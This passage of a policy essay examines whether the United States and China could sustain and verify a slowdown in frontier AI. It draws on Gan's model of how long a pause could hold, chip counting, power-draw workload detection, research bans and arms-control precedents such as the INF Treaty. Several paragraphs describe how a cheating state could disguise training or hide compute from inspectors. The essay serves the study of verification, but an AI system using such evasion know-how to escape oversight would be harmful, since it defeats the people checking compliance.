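Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over the pause. Gan's equations then give a response window of about a month near the end of the pause, and monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of his original figure.

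But the limit depends more on how fast compute grows than on how much time passes. By month 18.9, compute in Gan's example has grown about ninefold. Plan A slows compute growth from the mid-2030s, and Forethought's figures imply that the world's total would rise about tenfold during the pause. At that pace, ninefold growth would take nearly five years, so the agreement might just last until the restart.

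This comparison is rough and probably generous. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, well before it reaches the level at which Plan A stops. More capable AI would speed up a secret project, and China's compute would be growing faster than the world's total.

The MIRI draft could hold longer, because it lets the council cap the production of AI chips. If the cap allowed compute to grow by 5% a year, ninefold growth would take about 45 years. But the cap would not be enough by itself. If better algorithms help a country that cheats as much as extra chips do, the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite would produce the same ninefold gain in two years. This is a good argument for their ban on research, even if they exaggerate the risk of extinction.

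Plan A is more vulnerable on this point. Under it, companies would publish new methods even when governments forbade their use, so a cheater could apply all the forbidden methods at once.

If the two governments could not agree to cap chip production, they could still plan for having less time to respond to a breakout as the pause went on. Gan suggests requiring progressively faster detection or scheduling an earlier restart. In his example, detecting a breakout within ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

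## Could each side check that the other had slowed down?

Inspectors checking a slowdown would have to find out how many AI chips the other country has and where they are, what the declared chips are computing, and whether researchers are continuing banned work elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, concludes that states could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. It adds that many of the tools have yet to be built or stress-tested.

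Governments could start counting chips with methods they already have, if they let each other's inspectors in. Checking what the chips are being used for is harder, and small-scale research may be impossible to rule out.

### Counting the chips

The two governments would first have to agree which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips, and leaves open whether people could also use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so inspectors could start with production records. They would compare the number of chips leaving each factory with the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and then with what each buyer declares. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this approach to searching for secret data centres, partly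 because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

Outsiders can already do some of the checking with public information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has legally bought foreign chips with the computing power of more than 460,000 Nvidia H100s. These purchases are fairly easy to estimate because the sellers are public companies. Governments could also order companies to say where the chips are.

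Sales records are less useful once somebody resells the chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

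Customs records can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This mismatch suggests large-scale smuggling but doesn't show where any particular chip went. Investigators need shipping documents and company records for that, and they find far fewer of those. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth only about $13.4 million in total. Foreign trade records also wouldn't help with chips that China makes itself, which foreign inspectors would have to count at the factory.

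Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, which can detect their buildings and heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one independent check among several. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also suggests looking for unusual electricity use. Both methods work best on the giant sites that companies build when they aren't trying to hide them. If a chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 10,000 chips use 14 megawatts, which a large factory could hide in the electricity use of its other machines.

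Inspections are more dependable and need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. But inspectors can't count undeclared chips unless they may also visit suspicious sites at short notice. Governments would probably resist such visits most at military sites, where proving compliance could mean revealing secrets.

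A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply shows the maximum distance between the chip and that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make a different device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think this method will probably need chips with better security.

### Checking what the chips are doing

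Checking that a data centre is switched off is easier than checking that it is doing only permitted work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that a reliable agreement today would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. But most people would want to keep using existing models during a slowdown, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running an already trained model).

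One way to check is to measure the electricity that chips use. During training, a chip regularly updates the model's internal values, which leaves a recognisable pattern in its power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples from a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on previously unseen models.

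Their instrument, attached to one chip, takes ten million readings a second. An ordinary electricity meter is much cruder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

A cheating owner would also try to disguise the training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested such disguises and found that a meter outside the chips could still detect training hidden among declared inference. The best disguise escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. A large run lasts for weeks or months, so the odds of escaping would presumably fall, and nearly doubling the compute needed would itself slow the project. But the test covered only synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, and a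 developer might find another way to train.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is more pessimistic. It calculates how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out if the owner did everything possible to defeat it. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading placed no limit on hidden work. A specific schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy could hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case.

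These findings are compatible with the more hopeful ones. Inspectors can often recognise training from its electricity use, but they can't prove from that alone that no training is taking place.

The Institute for Progress compares rerunning work to a tax audit. The chips' owner records everything they have done, and inspectors rerun a small sample to see whether the results match. The recorded work also has to account for nearly all of the chips' time. The two governments would first have to build a computing cluster that both trusted to handle the owner's code and data without exposing trade secrets.

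Inspectors could also monitor the connections between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for both sides to check later. Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler measure of dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128 and giving each group only a slow connection to the outside. Such a connection could carry text answers to users but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

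Security features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to Baker and colleagues. But owners might have to replace less secure chips, and each government would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed. The power tests by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson's team both used Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk estimates that about half of the computing power inside China comes from chips designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies, so someone would have to repeat the tests on those chips.

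### What could hidden chips train?

No inspection system will find every chip, so governments need to know how much damage the missing ones could do. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. About a million of these are in data centres abroad, where the host country could inspect them. The example below starts with the 1.8 million inside China and makes these assumptions:

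- Each H100-equivalent performs 10²⁰ FLOP a day. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* equates 27 million of them running for 100 days with about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is slightly more.
- The hidden chips run without interruption on a single training run, as efficiently as if they were all in one data centre.
- The run needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms. That is 1,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement and about 250 times what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.
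- The number of hidden chips stays the same throughout.

The number of days a run takes is its total computation divided by the computation the hidden chips do each day. If China hid 5% of its chips, or 90,000, they would perform 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and finish the run in 111 days.

The last two columns show how long the same chips would need to match that model two years later, when better algorithms have reduced the computation required. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, but the Institute for Progress thinks the rate may be at least tenfold.

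| Share hidden | Hidden chips | Days needed today | Days after two years of threefold gains | Days after two years of tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 5,556 | 617 | 56 |
| 1% | 18,000 | 556 | 62 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 90,000 | 111 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 18% | 324,000 | 31 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Plan A gives the highest estimate, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it began a year before the deal. A reader quotes this passage in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, where the forecasters say they remain substantially uncertain about secret projects. In the plan, China has 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so the hidden stock would be about 1% to 18% of China's own. Astral Codex Ten describes it as 1.5% of China's chips, which makes the problem sound much smaller.

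A real project would probably take longer than the table suggests, because developers need compute for experiments as well as for the final run. If the experiments took three times as much compute as the final run, every figure in the table would be four times as high. Smuggled chips are also harder to maintain, because Nvidia would not service them.

But a hidden stock of this size would be easy to miss. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide, more than ten times the 90,000 chips in the 5% row, so an outside estimate could not confirm that a country had declared 95% of its chips. The two governments would need to agree on a verified starting count soon, because the number of chips to trace keeps growing.

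Hidden capacity could also be in known data centers. If rerunning declared work left 5.9% of capacity unexplained across China, the share that could be hidden would be slightly larger than in the 5% row. But an owner would struggle to use it for one large run, because it would be spread in small slices across many machines.

The difficulty of verification also depends on how large a training run is permitted. Even 1,800 hidden chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days, so enforcing a limit that low requires accounting for almost every chip. Better algorithms can also offset improvements in inspection. Reducing the share of chips that are hidden from 5% to 1% makes a secret run take five times as long, but two years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency cut the time it takes by a factor of nine.

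### Why research is harder to check than hardware

MIRI's draft bans research into more capable AI partly to prevent these gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce or check such a ban, but Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

The main difficulty is that researchers may need very little equipment to develop a valuable idea. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so they could do this kind of research on equipment the agreement allowed. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. Researchers can also take an idea across a border without moving any equipment,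 which makes it harder to track than a data centre.

Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger cluster. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for governments to know who most of them are. Most of these people would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

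Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find secret projects. A large project stays secret only if many people keep quiet, and governments could offer them money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would take a much greater risk than an American banker who reports fraud, and a small, loyal team might not include a whistleblower.

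Inspectors could also interview researchers separately and look for contradictions, but people who lie well may go undetected, and polygraphs do not reliably catch them. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals without the other country's permission. This intelligence is harder to use in a dispute, because a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source.

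Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. An automated reviewer could search their code for banned methods and report only violations, so human inspectors would not have to read trade secrets. Inspectors could also check each large training run for new methods that affect frontier AI. A secret team could still make a discovery on a few chips, but it couldn't use the biggest monitored clusters to exploit it. It would have to rely on hidden chips, which is another reason to count chips carefully.

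Checking becomes harder as AI takes over research. A secret project today needs scarce human experts, whom governments can watch. Once AI systems can do the work, such a project will need only a capable model, which is easy to copy, and enough chips to run it. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. A research ban would therefore be easier to check if governments introduced it before such models were widely available.

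### Does AI have an equivalent of naval tonnage?

Sceptics argue that governments have nothing suitable to measure. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that governments could limit battleships by tonnage in the 1920s but that AI has no equivalent measure, because a model's number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) reveals little about what it can do. It also argues that a research programme that obeys an agreement looks the same as one that breaks it. R Street therefore supports talks with China but opposes binding limits.

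R Street is right about parameters, but neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A depends on counting them. Chips are a better equivalent of tonnage. They are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them, as Scher and colleagues point out. Inspectors can count large clusters, and a country can't build up a large stock quickly. The comparison is still imperfect, because a limit on chips would need regular tightening as algorithms improved.

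The argument about indistinguishable programmes is stronger. From the outside, a data centre used to answer customers' questions can look much like one used to train a new model. Power readings and reruns can help inspectors tell these apart. But a small team improving a medical chatbot may use much the same methods as a team working on more general AI, and inspectors have no comparably good way to distinguish the two. R Street's scepticism is therefore more convincing about a ban on research than about a cap on large training runs.

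### What is ready, and who is paying?

The methods that need the most political trust are the closest to being ready. The less intrusive ones mostly need more engineering.

| Method | State in late 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | In use to investigate smuggling | Access to the other country's records and factories |
| Satellites and intelligence | In use | More work on finding AI chips |
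| Inspections and interviews | Could start now | Consent and rights of access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start now | Rewards and protection from retaliation |
| Power sensors and reruns | Early tests | Trusted clusters and tests against skilled cheats |
| Devices that record network traffic | Designs | Working prototypes and protection from tampering |
| Security features in chips | Limited versions exist | Stronger designs and probably new chips |

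If leaders wanted an agreement before verification technology was ready, they would have to rely heavily on inspectors and intelligence agencies, and it is uncertain for how long. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that in less than two years engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside existing chips and check their work. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress found that no AI verification technology was mature and that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. Scher and Thiergart may have been right about the engineering, but an estimate like theirs means little until somebody funds a team to do the work.

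Early work on verification would be cheap by the industry's standards. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. The Institute for Progress thinks an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. By comparison, one company, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

A full data centre would cost more. RAND estimates $37 million to $50 million for a small secure one and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one, but these figures are for a data centre that protects models from theft. The institute wants a separate data centre for verification, because monitoring equipment can give thieves new ways in. None of these sums is the cost of monitoring a whole country, and Gan's estimates of how long an agreement could last depend heavily on that cost.

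Much of the public funding for verification technology has only been proposed. The Institute for Progress wants government, companies and philanthropists to form a consortium to build it. It also wants research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military technology, and at the National Science Foundation. The foundation has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a new type of research organisation, and some of that could go to verification, although the programme is not specifically for it. The institute is also asking Congress for at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have many jobs besides verification.

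For now, much of the research comes from nonprofits such as RAND and MIRI, with some help from small companies and donors. The firm Amodo Design supplied the sensors for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), one of the newest tests of ways to check that a chip is doing its declared work. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wrote in July that he had recently recommended grants to organisations building monitoring technology.

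More money for verification would help most if some of it paid people to try to defeat the checks. The Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for breaking the rules without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken them. The institute accepts that national intelligence services would be more skilled than any contestant, so a verification system that held up in the contest could still fail against a government.

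China's role is also unsettled. The institute acknowledges that American government funding might make other countries trust the devices less, but thinks speed probably matters more. It suggests that the two governments use their AI dialogue to discuss which technologies each would accept. Chinese engineers who saw the devices only after Americans had finished them would probably want to search every part for hidden functions before letting one into a Chinese data centre.

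## What do past agreements between rivals show?

In the early 1980s, American and Soviet officials both worried that the other side's inspectors would spy on them. In 1987 they still agreed to station inspectors outside each other's missile plants. This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI slowdown, but rival governments have also refused agreements, withdrawn from them and secretly violated them.

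| Agreement | Relations at the time | What it limited | How governments checked | What happened | Had informed people called it impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Rivals at peace | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and newspapers | Held for over a decade, until Japan left | No, though they doubted limits on armies |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Wartime allies becoming enemies | All nuclear weapons | International inspectors (proposed) | Moscow refused | Some Americans who had worked on it expected a refusal |
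| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Improving | All biological weapons | No inspections | Secret Soviet programme | Many thought nobody could check it |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Improving | Long-range missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Launcher numbers froze but warheads multiplied; US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 | A similar freeze had failed in 1964 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Very hostile at first, then improving | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | Both sides destroyed all of them; treaty ended in 2019 | Yes, widely |
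| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Little hostility over this issue | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | National reports and trade rules | Nearly every country joined | Manufacturers doubted it was practical |

### Counting battleships and missile silos

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship tonnage of five navies. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy less. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about a new one "from one source or another", according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought it would hardly matter. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, because trained civilians could quickly become soldiers and factories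 that made passenger planes could switch to bombers.

Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The R Street Institute argues that the treaty had merely shifted the competition in favour of the country willing to defect, since the others had spent years planning their navies around its limits. This seems too harsh. The treaty held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, and Japan had to give two years' notice, so the others had time to start building.

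Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles in a similar way. A proposed freeze had failed in 1964, when checking it would have required inspections that neither side really wanted. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments signed SALT I, which froze the number of launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, but the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by then, so a freeze no longer preserved an American lead. If that mattered as much as the satellites did, the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models should also make an agreement on AI easier.

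SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on AI chips would leave a similar gap if researchers could keep improving algorithms.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains that the ABM Treaty served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so people could support it for different reasons. An AI slowdown could also appeal both to officials who fear losing control of AI and to those who want to preserve a lead.

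### Two failures

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment for them. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

Moscow instead wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls to follow. It abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan that December, and the plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

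Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had led the work on an earlier version of the plan, feared that Baruch's rule on vetoes would guarantee that the Soviets refused. Stalin might have refused their version too, since he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Either version would have stopped his scientists while the Americans kept what they knew. Chinese commentators object to an AI freeze on the same grounds, although China is months behind the United States and the Soviet Union was years behind.

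The Biological Weapons Convention failed in a different way. It banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. American suspicions grew in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

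R Street uses this case to warn that an AI treaty would bind only the honest side. The comparison is fair for small research teams, which inspectors might never find. But the convention had no inspections, so it does not show that they would have failed. In the 1990s Washington opposed routine inspections, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme.

Cheating on one treaty does not always prevent rivals from agreeing to another. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Moscow was violating the ABM Treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk while it negotiated the INF Treaty. The two governments resolved the radar dispute only in 1989.

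### From "non-starter" to treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could hit most Western European capitals. NATO decided in 1979 to negotiate over such missiles and, if the talks failed, to put 572 American ones in Europe. These would include 108 Pershing IIs, which Moscow feared could destroy its leadership with almost no warning.

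In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles, which had not yet been installed, if Moscow scrapped all the missiles it already had. Most analysts considered this "zero option" a non-starter, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), and some of its supporters in Washington seem to have backed it for that reason.

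For several years the sceptics looked right. The Soviet government rejected the offer. In 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, suggested a compromise to his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods, but neither government supported it. When the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He then gave up one Soviet demand after another:

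- In October 1985 he stopped asking for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons.
- In October 1986, at a summit in Reykjavik, he offered to remove all these missiles from Europe, but only if Reagan accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned missile defence.
- In February 1987 he dropped that condition.
- In April 1987 he agreed to include the Oka, a new Soviet missile with a tested range of only 400 km.
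- In July 1987 he gave up the missiles in Asia as well.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and monitored one plant in each country around the clock.

The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, was especially hard to monitor because it also made a legal long-range missile whose first stage was practically identical to the SS-20's. The Americans developed a sensor that could distinguish banned missiles from legal ones as they left the plant, without revealing the legal missile's design.

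Accounts differ on who wanted the inspections. Bohlen and colleagues, some of them former American negotiators, say that Washington nearly always made the demands and the Soviets often resisted. But the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified records, describes Gorbachev offering more inspection in the spring of 1987 than Washington was prepared to accept. Both accounts may be right, since a leader can offer inspections in principle while his negotiators fight over the details. Washington also backed away from its own demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" once officials thought about Soviet inspectors in American factories.

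### What changed in Moscow?

The American missiles gave Moscow something to gain from a deal. Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple", as Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Moscow had also signalled that it was ready to talk again by the end of 1984, before Gorbachev took over. Bohlen and colleagues doubt the treaty would have happened without the deployment.

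Gorbachev made concessions not only because of pressure but also because he wanted to end the arms race, which he saw as dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired, and Savranskaya and Blanton describe a Soviet leadership preparing for a long confrontation.

Gorbachev also had to get around his generals. He conceded the Oka in a meeting with the American secretary of state, and only then invited his chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to join. The defence minister called the concession a "state crime". Weeks later an amateur pilot from West Germany landed a small plane next to Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister. Reagan overruled the officials who turned against the zero option once Moscow had accepted it.

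Earlier technical work made these choices easier. Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 km a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they would cover less than 50 km a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Soviet scientists later helped persuade Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, so he could stop insisting on limits to it.

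The Soviet General Staff had also drafted a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, which Gorbachev announced in January 1986. Its drafters expected Washington to refuse, just as some backers of the zero option had expected Moscow to refuse. Both proposals were partly propaganda but became useful once leaders took them seriously.

One case cannot show how much each factor contributed. The deployment probably made the zero option attractive to Moscow. Gorbachev's arrival best explains why agreement came in 1987 rather than much later. The technical work helped him defend the decision and helped both sides check that it was carried out. The sceptics of 1981 judged the Soviet leaders of the time correctly, but those leaders were dead or out of power by 1987.

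The lesson about pressure is hard to apply to AI. NATO could trade away its missiles because soldiers could destroy them. A country that builds a stronger AI model to gain bargaining power can delete the model, but its researchers will still know how to build another.

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty bound only two countries while others kept building the missiles it banned. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could face the same complaint if other countries caught up.

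### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power at a lower cost. Coe and Vaynman argue that such deals are rare because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help their own country win a war or an arms race. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but in their view a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

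In their model, a deal has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it doesn't pay, and they must not learn so much that their own government would do better to break the deal and exploit the information. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the first condition is:

(chance that cheating succeeds or inspectors catch it) × (value of the deal) ≥ (chance of success × gain from success) − cost of trying

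Suppose, using invented values, that one round of secret work has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 100, trying costs 1 and the deal is worth 20. The right-hand side is then 9, and inspectors need at least a 39% chance of catching an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. If access that gives them a 30% chance reveals too many secrets, no deal is possible. If the secrets stay safe until that chance exceeds 60%, any access that gives inspectors a chance between 39% and 60% would work.

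Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein's life, and inspections of his palaces could have helped the United States overthrow him. The CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had.

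The argument explains well why inspections are difficult, but less well why governments sometimes change their minds about them. The missile designs at Votkinsk were still secret in 1987. Better inspection methods helped protect them, but Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider enforcement.

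Exposed secrets would also make an AI pause harder to sustain than Gan's model suggests, because its monitoring costs include only resources.

### Inspecting an AI data centre

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easiest when the things to be checked are large, few and far from other secrets. They note that producing nuclear material takes big plants, while a small team could turn it into a bomb at any of many military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this pattern and required comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases.

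Large commercial data centres are more like the plants. They are relatively few, private companies own most of them, and an inspector can count the chips in one without learning much about the army.

Letting inspectors check what the chips are computing is riskier. The same building may hold customers' data, work for intelligence agencies and the weights of a company's best model, which are the numbers that determine its output. An inspector who copied the weights could wipe out the lead that a freeze was supposed to preserve. Details of the power and cooling systems would also help someone planning sabotage.

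The sensor at Votkinsk suggests a solution, which is to build instruments that reveal only the one fact being checked. Power sensors and automated code reviewers for AI have the same purpose. But the Votkinsk sensor had to recognise a physical object, while an AI sensor has to recognise a kind of computation that the owner may be trying to disguise.

China would probably find inspections harder to accept than the United States would, because its government keeps more information secret. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over inspections for decades. The Americans wanted them because they already revealed more about themselves than the Soviets did, and the Soviets refused because they would have had to give up more secrecy.

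### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments that scrap missiles no longer pay to maintain and replace them. AI companies make money from better models, so a slowdown would cost them revenue. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general problem with technology that has both military and civilian uses, since states want to limit the arms race without losing the civilian benefits. The case for an AI slowdown therefore depends mainly on avoiding a disaster, and officials can dispute that risk more easily than defence costs.

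The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to limiting private industry. Chemical companies sold ozone-damaging gases for refrigerators and spray cans, and many resisted controls. The agreement cut production in stages and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer countries later paid poorer ones to switch. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found new emissions of a banned gas. They traced much of the gas to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

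An AI agreement would lack two of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, but an AI company that stopped at today's models would have nothing equally good to sell in place of the next one. Secret production of the chemicals can also be detected from gas in the air, and secret AI training releases no such gas. A copied model would be harder to find than even a mobile missile, because it fits on a few storage drives, while the missile needs a factory, a launcher and a crew.

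AI also changes faster than missiles do. An SS-20 missile was about as dangerous in 1991 as it had been in 1987, but limits on chips would need regular tightening as AI improved. Each revision would give both sides another chance to quarrel or leave the agreement.

The INF Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons. Bohlen and colleagues think the insurance these weapons provided freed the two countries to make the treaty's dramatic concessions. A pause in frontier AI would instead restrict the most powerful systems, although the United States and China would keep their nuclear weapons and existing models.

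Some AI abilities are also too useful to the armed forces for either government to give up easily. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) compares cooperation on frontier AI safety with Cold War efforts to prevent accidental nuclear war. But he thinks neither country is likely to give up AI that can find new ways to break into an enemy's computers.

### What a list of treaties leaves out

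Four of the six attempts in the table achieved at least part of their aim, but that does not mean an AI agreement has a two-in-three chance. The table lists only famous cases, so it leaves out most of the failures, including the interwar talks on armies and air forces, the 1964 missile freeze and all the weapons that rivals never negotiated over. Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare". The three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

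The historical record leaves out negotiations that nobody tried, which could make agreement between rivals look easier or harder than it is. Many of those negotiations would have failed, but some might have succeeded if one government had made an offer, and nobody can tell from the record which ones.

People also remember predictions of failure selectively. They remember the zero option because the sceptics were wrong, and forget the many proposals that sceptics dismissed correctly. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) argues that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they want to overturn the international order the United States wants to preserve. An American official could have said much the same about the Soviet Union in 1981. Trachtenberg may be right about China's present leaders, but the INF Treaty is a reason to keep checking whether such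 judgements still hold.

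## When can expecting the other side to race bring the race about?

A government that expects its rival to race may decide to race as well. The rival sees this and speeds up, and each side then has evidence for what it had assumed. Critics of American AI policy often say this is happening between the United States and China. They are right only if each government would slow down once it expected the other to do the same. That depends on what each government wants and how well it can check what the other is doing.

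### Bank runs and railways

The sociologist Robert Merton named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear a rumour that it can't pay its depositors. The people who believe it line up to withdraw their money, the lines frighten others, and within two days the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in ways that make it true.

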